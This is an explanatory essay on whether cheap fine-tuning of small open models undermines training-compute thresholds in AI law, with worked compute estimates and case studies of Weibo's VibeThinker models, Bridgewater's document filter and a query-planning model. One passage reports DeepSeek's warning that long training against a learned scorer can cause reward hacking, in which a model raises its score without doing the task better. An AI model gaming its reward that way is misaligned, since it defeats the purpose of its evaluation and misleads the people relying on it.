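# Cheap specialised AI models and the limits of training-compute thresholds

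## Training-compute thresholds and specialised fine-tuning

A model's training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train it. Some laws set a training-compute threshold, above which the developer takes on extra duties, such as notifying a public authority or testing the model for dangerous abilities. The European Union has such thresholds in force, and American lawmakers have also set some.

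Legislators set the main training-compute thresholds high, to cover the largest general-purpose models. But small models are now cheap to specialise. A developer can download a trained model, fine-tune it on one kind of task for a few dollars to a few thousand, and sometimes match the scores of a frontier model (one of the most capable general models at the time) on that task. Some critics infer that regulators can no longer identify the models that matter by counting compute. Whether they are right depends on how compute is counted and what defenders of the thresholds wanted them to do.

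### Counting operations

Training compute is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations. Each operation is a single addition or multiplication of two numbers in the format that computers use for fractions. FLOP here means the total number of operations, not a chip's speed in operations per second. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law-journal article, likens this total to the distance a car has travelled. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) give the example of one NVIDIA A100, a common data-centre chip, which performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week at its full rated speed.

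For language models there is a shortcut that needs only two numbers:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

In the approximation C ≈ 6ND, C is the training compute, N is the number of parameters (the adjustable values that training sets), and D is the number of tokens (words or fragments of words) that the model processes during training. If a model uses only part of its parameters for any one token, N counts only that part. The factor of six comes from two steps. For each token, the model first computes a prediction, which takes about two operations per parameter. The training program then works backwards through the network to find out how each parameter should change, which takes about four more. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, compared the approximation with a fuller calculation for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. The approximation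 gave 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, about 6% less than the fuller calculation's 4.06 × 10^25.

The European Commission (2025), in its guidelines for providers of general-purpose models, gives the example of a model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion training tokens. Training it takes 6 × (3.8 × 10^9) × (3.3 × 10^12), or about 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP. That is roughly 400 weeks of work for a single A100 at full speed, and more in practice, since training usually reaches only 20% to 60% of a chip's rated speed. If somebody downloads the finished model and trains it for one more week on one A100, they add at most 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP, about 0.25% of what the original developer used, which barely changes the total that a compute threshold is applied to.

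The lines that matter most are these:

- **10^23 FLOP.** Above this figure the Commission ordinarily regards a model as "general-purpose", provided it can generate language, or images or video from text, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*.
- **10^25 FLOP.** Above this figure the EU's AI Act attaches a presumption that the model rivals the most advanced ones and so poses "systemic risk", which brings duties of evaluation, incident reporting and cybersecurity.
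- **10^26 FLOP.** This was the general reporting line in President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, which President Trump revoked, and California wrote the same figure into its frontier-AI law, SB 53, in 2025.

The Commission's example model falls just short of the lowest training-compute threshold. Its developer would have needed about 130 times as much compute to reach 10^25 FLOP.

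### Why regulators count compute

Heim and Koessler, of the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford, gave one of the fullest defences of training-compute thresholds. Their main reason is that compute correlates with capability. Researchers have found scaling laws, which show that models trained with more compute make smaller prediction errors, and models with smaller errors tend to do better at practical tasks. Developers can also calculate training compute in advance, because they decide how large the model will be and how much data it will process before they book tens of thousands of chips. A regulator can therefore ask for precautions during training, such as protection against theft of the model, before the model's abilities can be tested.

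Outsiders can also check training compute, because a cloud company can see how many chips a customer used and for how long without reading the customer's code or data. The cost of training rises with compute. At the rental price that Heim and Koessler assumed, 10^25 operations cost about $7 million and 10^26 about $70 million, so a high threshold exempts universities and small firms.

They also argue that compute is hard to game, because a developer who trains with less of it, using the same methods, gets a weaker model. Of their arguments, this one is the most vulnerable to cheap specialisation, because somebody who starts from another company's finished model benefits from all the compute that went into it and pays for almost none.

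Heim and Koessler stress that training compute is only a "very crude proxy" for risk. Compute correlates with prediction error, prediction error with capability, and capability with risk, but each correlation is loose. Risk also depends on how many people want to misuse a model and how well society can defend itself. They argue that a threshold should serve *only* as an initial filter. Models above it would undergo capability tests and risk assessments, and the developer's required safeguards would depend on the results. They compare this to the US Environmental Protection Agency's ecological assessments, which first check whether a contaminant exceeds a set concentration and proceed to a full study only if it does.

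Nearly everyone who has written about the design of such rules shares this view. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) gives compute the same role, with separate thresholds for capability and for risk. Even *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which lists several defects of compute as a metric, concludes that if regulators use it at all, it may work best as a cheap first screen. The screen may not stay selective, however. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast that 103 to 306 models will have passed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, whereas Erben and colleagues think a threshold works best when it picks out the top 10 to 20.

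The defence of thresholds as a filter is much stronger for false alarms than for misses. If the threshold catches a harmless model, the developer runs some tests, shows the results and may be exempted, which is little more than a nuisance. But a dangerous model below the threshold never triggers the tests that might reveal the danger. Heim and Koessler accept that some low-compute models could pose significant risks, and they leave these partly to other rules. That is reasonable as long as such models are rare, not very dangerous, or covered by another law. The dispute over cheap specialised models is about whether this is still the case.

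### Making a small model good at one thing

Nearly every language model begins with pre-training, in which it learns to predict the next token across trillions of tokens of text. This stage produces a base model and usually takes most of the compute. All later training is called post-training. The simplest kind is supervised fine-tuning, in which the developer collects example questions with good answers and trains the model to make those answers more likely. Heim and Koessler write that fine-tuning usually takes around 1% as much compute as pre-training, and no more than about 14% in any case they knew of, apart from one small robotics model.

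Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards needs only questions whose answers a program can check, not example answers. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek-AI used mathematics problems with known results and programming problems with test cases. Its training method, group relative policy optimisation, comes from its earlier paper *DeepSeekMath* (2024) and compares a model's answers with one another.

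For example, the model might answer one question 16 times. The checking program gives each correct answer 1 and each wrong answer 0. If four are correct, the group's average is 0.25, so a correct answer is 0.75 above the average and a wrong one is 0.25 below it. The original method also divides these differences by the standard deviation of the group's scores, but some later variants don't. The training program then adjusts the parameters to make the above-average answers more likely and the others less likely, and moves on to the next question.

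When c of k answers are correct, each correct one scores 1 − c/k above the group average, as *Group Adaptive Clipping Policy Optimization* (2026) sets out. One success in 16 attempts therefore gets 0.94, while each of 15 successes gets 0.06, so training most strongly reinforces correct answers that the model rarely produces. If all 16 attempts fail, every score equals the average and there is nothing to reinforce. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) makes the more general point that the model learns from the spread of scores within a group, however many answers were wrong. The base model must already succeed occasionally, so a cheap run of this kind depends heavily on which one is used.

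Reinforcement learning can still change a model a great deal. DeepSeek-AI trained R1-Zero for 10,400 steps, with 32 questions per step and 16 answers per question, or about 5.3 million answers. Its accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics contest for school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The base model was DeepSeek's large V3, and R1-Zero remained limited at writing and general question answering. But *DeepSeekMath* had already reported that a much smaller model, with 7 billion parameters, beat every open model of 7 to 70 billion parameters on two mathematics benchmarks after reinforcement learning.

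Mathematics and code suit the method because answers are easy to check. For many other tasks no automatic checker exists, so the developer has to train a second model to score the answers. DeepSeek-AI did this for general helpfulness, but only in the last 400 steps of the final stage, and warned that longer training against such a scorer may lead to reward hacking, in which a model raises its score without doing the task better. Success at contest problems is therefore weak evidence that an equally cheap run would work for tasks such as advice on laboratory biology.

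A developer can also avoid most of the trial and error through distillation, which means training a small "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher". The teacher's worked solutions serve as the example answers in supervised fine-tuning. DeepSeek-AI made and released several small models this way. The compute-intensive learning happens once, in the teacher, and under the Commission's guidelines the compute used to train the teacher need not count towards the student's total.

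The last part of the technique, the low-rank adapter, reduces the memory that fine-tuning needs. Full fine-tuning changes every parameter, and the chips must hold several extra numbers in memory for each. An adapter leaves the original parameters frozen and trains a small addition to them. A weight matrix W becomes W + γBA, where B and A are thin matrices and γ is a constant. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. An adapter of rank 1, the smallest possible, adds one column and one row, or 8,192 numbers.

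*LoRA Without Regret*, by Thinking Machines, a company that works on fine-tuning methods, reports that small adapters matched full fine-tuning in reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, even at rank 1. The company's explanation is that the rewards carry little information. A right-or-wrong score provides about one bit, so 10,000 problems with 32 answers each supply some 320,000 bits, and a rank-1 adapter for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model has about 3 million parameters in which to store them. Full fine-tuning usually takes around ten times as many chips as running the model, whereas training an adapter takes only slightly more. The reduction in operations is smaller, because a frozen parameter still requires four operations per token instead of six, by the count of Erben and colleagues. Adapters mainly widen access to training, since anyone with modest hardware and an open-weight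 model (one whose parameters are free to download) can try it.

### What the objection has to show

Heim and Koessler anticipated part of this. They cited estimates that post-training can improve a model as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would. They still advised regulators to count only pre-training compute, partly because re-measuring every fine-tuned version would be impractical. They also expected post-training would not let models "leapfrog" whole generations of larger ones.

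A year later Heim also co-authored the study by Erben and colleagues, which expresses more concern. It recommends counting, by default, all computation that directly contributes to updating the final model's parameters. It also describes how thresholds could fail altogether if developers stopped training bigger base models and kept improving existing ones through cheap post-training. The study found no sign of this in 2025, but its evidence was the continued growth of training compute for leading models. That growth shows that frontier developers still buy compute, but it is little evidence of whether another developer's small model can match theirs on a single task. The study acknowledges that compute is not a reliable predictor of performance on individual tasks. One of its examples is a 1.3-billion-parameter model whose accuracy on grade-school mathematics rose from 45% to 68% with about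 2% extra compute.

Critics have since put the point more strongly. *Small models, big threats* (2026) draws on more than 5,000 models and finds that the size needed for competitive benchmark scores fell by as much as ten times in a year; it calls for a rethink of rules that rely mainly on compute. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) adds that fine-tuning typically takes less than 1% of pre-training compute, and that distillation may keep capable models below the lines entirely. These are good reasons for concern. They do not yet amount to the conclusion that cheap specialised models defeat compute thresholds, which needs three claims:

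1. A cheap training run brings a model level with frontier models on some task.
2. That task can cause serious harm.
3. The rule misses a model that it was meant to catch.

All three claims have to be true of the same model. A small model that equals the frontier at contest mathematics supports the claim about matching but not the claim about harm. One that gives some help with a dangerous task, but much less than frontier models give, may support the claim about harm, but it doesn't match the frontier. A dangerous model can also fall below the compute threshold without the rule having missed anything it was meant to catch. This is the case if legislators aimed the rule at general-purpose models and left narrow tools to other laws, or if the same statute lets a regulator designate a model regardless of its compute, as the AI Act does for general-purpose models.

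## VibeThinker: small models at mathematics and coding contests

Weibo, a Chinese social-media company, has produced two of the best-known small models that rival large ones on narrow tasks. In November 2025 it released VibeThinker-1.5B, which has 1.5 billion parameters and specialises in contest mathematics and programming. VibeThinker-3B, which has 3 billion parameters, followed in June 2026. Anyone can download either model.

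The smaller model averaged 74.4% on the 2025 AIME (AIME25), compared with 70.0% for DeepSeek's R1, which has 671 billion parameters. Weibo had started from a base model by the Chinese company Alibaba, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, which scored 4.3% on the same contest. *Tiny Model, Big Logic* (Xu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) describes how Weibo achieved this improvement.

### Varied solutions first, then reinforcement learning

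Weibo began with supervised fine-tuning on worked solutions, a form of distillation. Developers usually keep the version of the model with the highest Pass@1, the chance that a single attempt is right. Weibo instead chose the version with the highest Pass@K, the chance that at least one of K attempts is right.

Suppose one version of a model always solves five problems out of ten and never solves the other five. Its Pass@1 and Pass@8 are both 50%. Another version solves each of the ten problems 40% of the time, so its Pass@1 is only 40% but its Pass@8 is about 98%. Reinforcement learning needs a mixture of right and wrong answers to the same problem, which the second version produces on all ten problems and the first on none.

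To find versions of the model that gave varied solutions, Weibo divided mathematics into algebra, geometry, calculus and statistics, and had a language model write test problems for each. It saved copies of the model, known as checkpoints, at intervals during fine-tuning and picked the one with the highest Pass@K in each field. It then merged the four specialists by averaging their parameters. Xu and colleagues report that the merged model did very well on Pass@1 as well as Pass@K, so the variety did not reduce its accuracy.

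Some outside evidence supports starting with variety. *Selecting Diverse SFT Traces Improves Post-RL Generalization* (2026) compared models fine-tuned on diverse solutions with models fine-tuned on similar ones, gave both the same reinforcement learning, and found that the models trained on diverse solutions did better. However, the experiment tested the choice of solutions and did not test Weibo's separate step of merging checkpoints.

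For the reinforcement learning itself, Weibo modified group relative policy optimisation, the method that DeepSeek used. The modified version, called MaxEnt-Guided Policy Optimization, multiplies each answer's score by a weight that depends on how often the model solved that problem:

w = exp(−λD), where D = p ln(p / 0.5) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p) / 0.5)

Here p is the share of correct answers in the group, and D measures how far that share is from one half. The constant λ controls how quickly the weight falls as p moves away from one half, and setting λ to zero restores the original method. Xu and colleagues do not give the λ they used, so the table below uses two values, for groups of 16 answers.

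| Correct answers out of 16 | D | Weight if λ = 1 | Weight if λ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 4 or 12 | 0.13 | 0.88 | 0.59 |
| 1 or 15 | 0.46 | 0.63 | 0.16 |

Under the original method, which divides by the standard deviation, a single correct answer among 16 attempts scores 3.87, while a correct answer to a problem solved in half the attempts scores 1.00. With λ at 4, the weight cuts the first score to 0.62, so the problem solved half the time has more influence. With λ at 1, the rare correct answer still has more influence, with a score of 2.45.

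Xu and colleagues reason that a model learns most from problems it is most uncertain about. They also write that their method encourages correct solutions that the model seldom produces. Reinforcement learning with group scores does this in general, but the weight reduces the effect on problems that the model nearly always fails.

Weibo trained the model on mathematics first, with a limit of about 16,000 tokens that it later raised to 32,000, and then on programming.

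### What $7,800 paid for

The fine-tuning and reinforcement learning together took about 3,900 hours of computing on NVIDIA H800 chips, or $7,800 at a rental price of $2 an hour. Xu and colleagues put the equivalent cost at $294,000 for DeepSeek R1 and $535,000 for MiniMax-M1, another large Chinese model. DeepScaleR, an earlier 1.5-billion-parameter model from Berkeley, cost $4,500 but scored only 31.5% on AIME25, so money alone did not produce VibeThinker's result.

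All these figures are for post-training. A fuller account of the compute behind VibeThinker-1.5B has three entries:

| Source of compute | Calculation | FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba's pre-training of the base model | 6 × 1.54 billion parameters × 18 trillion tokens | about 1.7 × 10^23 |
| Weibo's post-training | 3,900 hours × 3,600 seconds × 989 trillion operations a second | at most 1.4 × 10^22 |
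| Teacher models that wrote the solutions | Weibo does not name them | unknown |

The 18 trillion tokens are an assumption based on the base model's family, the general Qwen2.5 models. Xu and colleagues give no count, and any extra mathematical training by Alibaba would raise the total. The post-training figure is an upper limit because it assumes that every H800 ran at its full rated speed for 16-bit arithmetic throughout. At the more usual 20% to 60% of rated speed, Weibo's post-training would have used about 2% to 5% as much compute as the pre-training.

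The two known entries add up to about 1.8 × 10^23 FLOP, slightly above the EU's threshold for general-purpose models and about a fiftieth of its threshold for systemic risk. A developer who also had to pre-train the base model would need at least 12 times as much compute as Weibo used.

The missing entry, the cost of producing the training data, could be the largest of the three. Most of the data came from public datasets, and Weibo generated the rest. The cost includes training and running the models that wrote the solutions in the data, although other users of the same models and datasets share it.

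DeepSeek's models were probably among the teachers, judging by the successor model, VibeThinker-3B, which identified itself as DeepSeek. A model can pick up another model's name by imitating its outputs. When a Hugging Face user asked about the name, WeiboAI, the developers' account on the model-sharing site, replied that some of the mathematical training data came from open datasets on the internet and might have mixed origins. In another thread, *Will data be open sourced?*, the developers said they were considering releasing more of the data recipes and code. Until they do, outsiders cannot work out the teachers' compute or how much of the skill came from the teachers rather than from reinforcement learning.

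### The 3-billion-parameter successor

Weibo built the larger model on Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, an Alibaba base model for programming. In *VibeThinker-3B*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026) kept the earlier sequence and added several stages.

Weibo first took problems with reliable answers or software tests and rewrote them into many new ones. Teacher models generated several solutions to each new problem, and the majority answer became the answer key. Weibo kept several different solutions to the same problem but removed any that failed a check.

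Weibo then fine-tuned the model in two stages, with five passes through the whole collection followed by two through a harder selection. This selection included only solutions of at least 5,000 tokens to problems that VibeThinker-1.5B had failed in at least six of eight attempts. As before, Weibo merged the checkpoints that solved the widest range of problems.

Weibo applied reinforcement learning to mathematics, then programming, then science, using the same weighting formula. This time the model could use 64,000 tokens from the start. Weibo found that a tighter early limit cut off long chains of reasoning and that the model never fully recovered. It had found the opposite with the 1.5B model. The mathematics stage ended with a phase that rewarded shorter correct answers slightly more than longer ones. Weibo then collected correct solutions from the mathematics, programming and science checkpoints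 and fine-tuned a single model on them, so that it would not lose skills from earlier stages. A last round of reinforcement learning made the model better at following instructions.

VibeThinker-3B scored 94.3% on the 2026 AIME and 80.2% on version 6 of LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming-contest problems. Weibo also gave it four attempts at each of 32 problems from LeetCode, a programming-practice site. The problems came from eight contests held between 25 April and 31 May 2026. VibeThinker-3B passed all the hidden tests on 123 of its 128 submissions, compared with 122 for GPT-5.2 and all 128 for GPT-5.3-Codex.

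Weibo has not disclosed what the 3B model cost. In *VibeThinker-3B and the Strength of Post-Training*, the machine-learning researcher Sebastian Raschka points out that it has also not published the total chip hours or a full set of experiments that remove one stage at a time. Outsiders therefore cannot tell which stages mattered or whether the training as a whole was still cheap. The training had many more stages than the $7,800 run, for a model twice the size, and relied on teacher models to solve large numbers of new problems.

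### How close the models came to the frontier

The cost of VibeThinker-1.5B is known, but the model it matched, the January 2025 version of R1, was ten months older. OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, scored 94.6% on AIME25, 20 points higher than VibeThinker-1.5B. On LiveCodeBench version 5, VibeThinker-1.5B scored 55.9%, below even R1's 65.9%.

The 3B model came much closer to the leading models of its time. Xu and colleagues compare it with Google's Gemini 3 Pro, among others:

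| Benchmark | VibeThinker-3B | With 32 attempts | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME25 (school mathematics contest) | 91.4 | 96.7 | 96.0 |
| AIME26 (school mathematics contest) | 94.3 | 97.1 | 91.7 |
| HMMT25 (Harvard-MIT contest) | 89.3 | 95.4 | 97.5 |
| BruMO25 (Brown University contest) | 93.8 | 99.2 | 98.3 |
| IMO-AnswerBench (olympiad problems) | 76.4 | 80.6 | 83.1 |
| LiveCodeBench v6 (programming) | 80.2 | – | 87.4 |
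| OJBench (harder programming) | 38.6 | – | 58.8 |
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate science) | 70.2 | 72.9 | 91.9 |
| IFBench (following instructions) | 74.5 | – | 70.4 |

On ordinary single attempts, VibeThinker-3B is behind on seven of the nine benchmarks. It leads on AIME26 by 2.6 points, which is less than one problem in a 30-problem contest. Some of its deficits are modest for a model of its size, but it trails by 20 points on OJBench, which tests programming, one of its two specialities.

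The results in the column for 32 attempts come from a procedure that Weibo calls Claim-Level Reliability Assessment. The model attempts a problem 32 times, picks out five important claims from each attempt, and checks them itself. Each attempt's reliability score is the share of its claims that pass, raised to the fifth power, so an attempt scores 1 if all five pass and about 0.33 if four do. The procedure adds up the scores of attempts that reach the same answer and selects the answer with the highest total. An answer reached by three attempts with no failed claims would therefore beat one reached by eight attempts with one failed claim each, by 3.0 to 2.6.

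This is a legitimate way to use a small model, but it uses up much of the computation that a small model saves. Thirty-two attempts by a model with 3 billion parameters need as many operations as one attempt of the same length by a model with 96 billion, not counting any checking of the answers. Weibo did not run the procedure on the rival models, so comparing single attempts is fairer. Even a single attempt can be long. On Hugging Face, WeiboAI told a user whose answers kept getting cut off that hard problems might need a limit of 60,000 to 100,000 tokens.

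Weibo took most of its rivals' scores from their developers' reports and from public leaderboards. As Raschka notes, nobody ran all the models through the same tests, so differences of a few points may come from the instructions, the length limits or the marking. Such errors could also put Weibo at a disadvantage. For the 1.5B model, Xu and colleagues used a 131-problem version of LiveCodeBench v6, and they warn that some rivals may have used a 454-problem version, on which scores tend to be higher. Raschka's review and the press coverage use Weibo's numbers and include no new benchmark runs, though the open weights make such runs possible.

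The leading models that VibeThinker-3B matched date from late 2025 and early 2026. The main comparison includes Gemini 3 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, while their successors, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, appear only in the LeetCode results. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had all released newer models by December 2026.

The LeetCode test does include newer rivals, but it was too easy to show which of them was best. Five models passed on between 122 and 128 submissions. It also measures a narrow part of programming, since each problem requires one self-contained piece of code. VibeThinker-3B beat Claude Opus 4.6 by 123 to 111, but Raschka reports that Weibo did not train it to use software tools or carry out longer programming tasks. WeiboAI's *VibeThinker 1.5B*, the documentation for the smaller model, recommends that model for contest-style mathematics and coding.

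### Whether the models had met the problems before

A contest score means less if the training data contained the problems or close copies of them. Researchers disagree about how much this problem, called contamination, affects Alibaba's Qwen models, which both VibeThinker models are built on.

Xu and colleagues describe two possible explanations for why reinforcement learning sometimes seemed to improve Qwen2.5-7B even when the rewards were wrong. Wu and colleagues argued in 2025 that the model had learned problems from MATH-500, a popular mathematics benchmark, before fine-tuning. A model that has memorised an answer may need only a little more training to produce it. Another 2025 paper, by a different group whose first author is also named Wu, attributed the effect mainly to a good match between the model's existing abilities and the task. On that account, even poor rewards can bring out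 a skill the model already has.

Xu and colleagues at Weibo agree with the second group. Their main argument is that the base model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, cannot have memorised the AIME25 and HMMT25 problems because Alibaba released it in September 2024, before those problems existed. They add that other teams' fine-tuned versions of the same model scored below 20% on AIME 2024, which would be surprising if the base model had memorised the answers.

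The argument about dates is convincing for the base model, but it doesn't cover Weibo's own training data. Weibo released the 1.5B model nine months after the AIME25 contest, when the problems and solutions were already widely available online. To keep them out, Weibo deleted training examples that shared a run of ten words or symbols with a test problem. This filter catches copies but can miss a translation or a thorough rewording. The same problem applies to the 3B model and AIME26, which was held about four months before that model's release.

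The LeetCode contests are better evidence. The last one took place about two weeks before Weibo published its report, and The Decoder's *Sina's open model VibeThinker-3B aims to show reasoning compresses well* says they all took place after training ended. If that is right, the model cannot have trained on those problems, although they may resemble older ones. Contamination may have raised some of the mathematics scores, but it is unlikely to explain how the model solved nearly every problem in eight new contests.

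### Can reasoning fit into fewer parameters than knowledge?

Both models struggled on GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level questions in biology, physics and chemistry. VibeThinker-1.5B beat R1 on three mathematics contests but scored 46.7% here, against R1's 71.5%. VibeThinker-3B scored 70.2%, almost 22 points below Gemini 3 Pro, and the 32-attempt procedure raised its score by less than three points.

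Xu and colleagues explain the pattern with the Parametric Compression-Coverage Hypothesis. They argue that solving a contest problem relies on a few general operations, such as searching for an approach, checking it against the conditions, correcting mistakes and combining steps. A model can reuse these operations on many problems, so they fit into few parameters. Factual knowledge is less reusable. Knowing one compound's boiling point does not reveal another's, so a model that has to cover many subjects needs enough parameters to store many separate facts. If the hypothesis is right, large models would keep their advantage in general knowledge even if small ones caught up in reasoning.

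The hypothesis is plausible and fits the broad difference between the mathematics and science scores. It fits less well with another of Weibo's own results, in which Microsoft's Phi-4-Reasoning-Plus, with 14 billion parameters, scored 81.9% on GPQA-Diamond, practically the same as the 82.4% of DeepSeek V3.2, which has 671 billion. Either knowledge needs fewer parameters than the hypothesis suggests, or GPQA-Diamond is a poor measure of knowledge. The second is quite likely, since many of the test's questions require calculation and inference as well as recall.

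The 1.5B model's score on GPQA-Diamond rose from 16.4% to 46.7% during post-training, with no increase in parameters. Some of this gain probably did not come from new knowledge. Guessing among the four options would score about 25%, so the base model must often have failed to give a usable answer.

The OJBench result fits poorly with the other half of the hypothesis, that a small model should keep up on problems whose answers a computer can check. OJBench's programming problems are of this kind, yet VibeThinker-3B scored far below Gemini 3 Pro. Harder problems may require knowing more algorithms and techniques, in which case reasoning and knowledge are not easy to separate.

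Another, simpler explanation for the weak science scores is the models' training. Alibaba had specialised one base model in mathematics and the other in code, and Weibo then concentrated on the same subjects. A small model with more scientific training might have done better. Alibaba's Qwen3.5-4B, only slightly larger than VibeThinker-3B, scored 76.2% on GPQA-Diamond but did worse at every mathematics contest in the comparison. Separating the effect of size from the effect of training would require training models of several sizes on the same data with the same method. The two VibeThinkers do not allow this comparison because they differ in base model, data and training stages.

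If the hypothesis is roughly right, cheap specialisation will work better for some dangerous tasks than for others. A program can test whether an attack on software succeeds, so parts of cybersecurity resemble the contests VibeThinker does well in. Planning a biological experiment depends more on specialist knowledge. A small model could look up some of the facts it lacks, but it would need training to use search tools, which Weibo did not give VibeThinker-3B.

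## Specialised models for a single business task

Most office work, unlike contest problems, has no answer key. In June 2026 the hedge fund Bridgewater nevertheless reported that it had trained an open-weight model to beat the leading American models at part of its analysts' job, deciding which documents are worth reading. Its AI group, AIA Labs, trained the model on Tinker, Thinking Machines' fine-tuning service, and both companies published the results.

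### Bridgewater's document filter

Thinking Machines' *Learning to Replicate Expert Judgment in Financial Tasks* describes six tasks. In three, the model judges relevance: whether a news article matters to a senior investor, whether a central-bank document signals where interest rates are heading, and whether a research document helps to answer a given question. In two others, the model finds where boilerplate begins in a document or an email. The sixth task is to distinguish research documents that only repeat standard text from those that also contain new analysis, and to find the last page of that analysis.

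Accuracy here means agreement with Bridgewater's investors. They marked as relevant an article about a sharp fall in US stocks after President Trump threatened new tariffs on China, but marked one about his claim to Greenland as irrelevant. Both articles touch on geopolitics and finance, so sorting by subject would not separate them.

Versions of GPT, Claude and Gemini averaged about 50% accuracy when the prompt only stated each task. Bridgewater's experts then wrote fuller instructions and reframed some of the questions. For example, a small company's share offering is financial news, but it is too minor to interest an investor who follows whole economies. The experts therefore asked the models to sort articles as relevant and interesting, relevant but uninteresting, or irrelevant. Changes like this raised accuracy to the mid-70s, and the best frontier model reached 78.2%. Automatic methods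 for improving prompts did not raise accuracy further. Bridgewater's investors wanted at least 80% before they would trust a system in their daily work.

Bridgewater's own model reached 84.7%. It made about 30% fewer mistakes than the best frontier model and cost 13.8 times less to run per task.

The resulting model is cheap to run but not small, and Bridgewater and Thinking Machines give no figure for the cost of training it. Bridgewater started from Alibaba's Qwen3-235B, which has 235 billion parameters, more than 150 times as many as VibeThinker-1.5B. Alibaba trained Qwen3-235B on about 36 trillion tokens, and the model uses 22 billion of its parameters for each token, so pre-training took roughly 4.8 × 10^24 FLOP, nearly half of the EU's 10^25 threshold.

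### Why labels worked better than instructions

An experienced investor may see at once that an article is unimportant without being able to state the rule. Written instructions can include only what the expert can put into words. For reinforcement learning, the expert only has to label each document, and the model's answers are graded against those labels. The model can then learn patterns that nobody has written down, such as how large a share offering must be before it becomes interesting.

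Bridgewater first bought labels from vendors whose staff were not investment experts. Many of the labels were wrong, so models trained on them did badly. To avoid paying experts to check every label, Bridgewater trained a model on the vendors' labels and then tested it on the same examples. If the model's prediction still differed from the label, either the example was difficult or the label was wrong. Bridgewater sent only these examples to the experts. It kept a separate set of documents for the final test.

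Even with the corrected labels, an ordinary training run was not enough. The base model scored 44.8%. Group relative policy optimisation, the method described earlier for DeepSeek's models, took it to 73.5%, which is still below the best prompted frontier model. Bridgewater overtook that model only after three changes to the training:

- It trained on one batch from each task in rotation, where a simpler scheme would mix the tasks within every batch.
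- It used a different formula, called CISPO, to limit how strongly individual answers could change the model.
- It penalised the model for drifting away from a "teacher", which was an earlier copy of the same model.

With the teacher penalty, the score for an answer becomes

r = reward − β × average(log p_student − log p_teacher)

where p_student and p_teacher are the probabilities that the two copies assign to each token of the answer, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Every 20 steps, the current model replaced the teacher if it had reached a new best score on validation data. Leaving out any one of the three changes reduced the final accuracy to between 72% and 75%. Bridgewater's success therefore depended on skilled engineering as well as on labels.

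The comparison with frontier models is uneven because Bridgewater's model was trained on many labelled examples, while the frontier models were given only instructions. PYMNTS's *An AI Trained on Wall Street's Own Data Just Beat GPT* says the frontier models failed because the correct answers depended on Bridgewater's private workflows. Bridgewater's *Learning to Replicate Expert Judgment in Financial Tasks*, its edition of the same article, similarly credits the firm's proprietary labels of "investor taste". The comparison is fair enough for a company choosing which model to use. It is much weaker evidence of whether the tuned model is as capable as a frontier model, because nobody reports fine-tuning a frontier model on the same labels.

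Both companies also gain from a good result. Thinking Machines sells the training service, and Bridgewater discloses that its researchers' pay depends partly on the firm's revenues. The Decoder's *GPT and Claude failed Bridgewater's finance tests because the right answers were never public* notes that the figures come from the companies' own internal evaluation. The article does not give the number of test documents either, which makes the 6.5-point lead hard to judge. A score near 80% would have a margin of error of about ±5.5 points with 200 documents, and less than ±2 points with 2,000.

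In a follow-up project in August 2026, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026), from the University of Illinois and Bridgewater, trained a model to translate English questions into SQL, the standard language for querying databases, and evaluated it on a public test. Thinking Machines' *Putting Task Expertise into RL Achieves State-of-the-Art Performance on Text-to-SQL* reports that the model passed the human score of 92.96% when it answered each question 16 times and took the most common answer. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra scored in the mid-80s and cost about seven to eight times as much. The researchers released their code and data, so others can check the result. The result makes Bridgewater's more general claim, that a model tuned for one task can beat a prompted frontier model, considerably more believable.

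### A query planner with 4 billion parameters

In September 2026 Rohan Bansal trained a much smaller model to decide how a database program should carry out an SQL query, a task that needs no expert labels. Suppose someone asks which Japanese companies put out the most films and programmes in the 2000s, and the database has one table of titles, one of companies and one that links them. The program could match companies with links first and add the titles afterwards, or start with the titles. Every order gives the same answer, but some can take far longer than others, and the number of possible orders grows very quickly with the number of tables. Postgres, a widely used database program, chooses a plan by estimating how many rows each step will produce, and its estimates are often poor.

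A bad plan is easy to detect, because one can run it and time it. Bansal (2026), in *Training a 4B model to produce 81% faster query plans than Postgres*, illustrates the scoring with a query that takes 118 milliseconds under Postgres's default plan:

| Time with the model's plan | Score |
|---|---|
| 74 ms | +0.47 |
| 96 ms | +0.21 |
| 131 ms | −0.10 |
| 163 ms | −0.32 |

These scores are the natural logarithm of the ratio of the default time to the new time, so halving the time raises the score by as much as doubling the time lowers it.

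Before training, the 4-billion-parameter Qwen model could not produce a plan for 99 of the 113 test queries. Reinforcement learning alone would have had few plans to learn from, so Bansal first fine-tuned the model on about 500 records of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra doing the task. Bansal then ran the reinforcement learning on a rented machine with two H100 chips, while four copies of Postgres running at home timed the plans. The trained model cut the time for the 113 queries by 44.7%. The "81% faster" in the title is the same result expressed as speed, since 1 / (1 − 0.447) is about 1.81.

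This figure compares the model with Postgres's default plans. Beating those plans does not show that the small model is as good as GPT-6 Astra, which supplied the examples it learned from. The project does show how much a model can improve at a narrow task when a computer can score every attempt, and how useful a frontier model is for getting it started.

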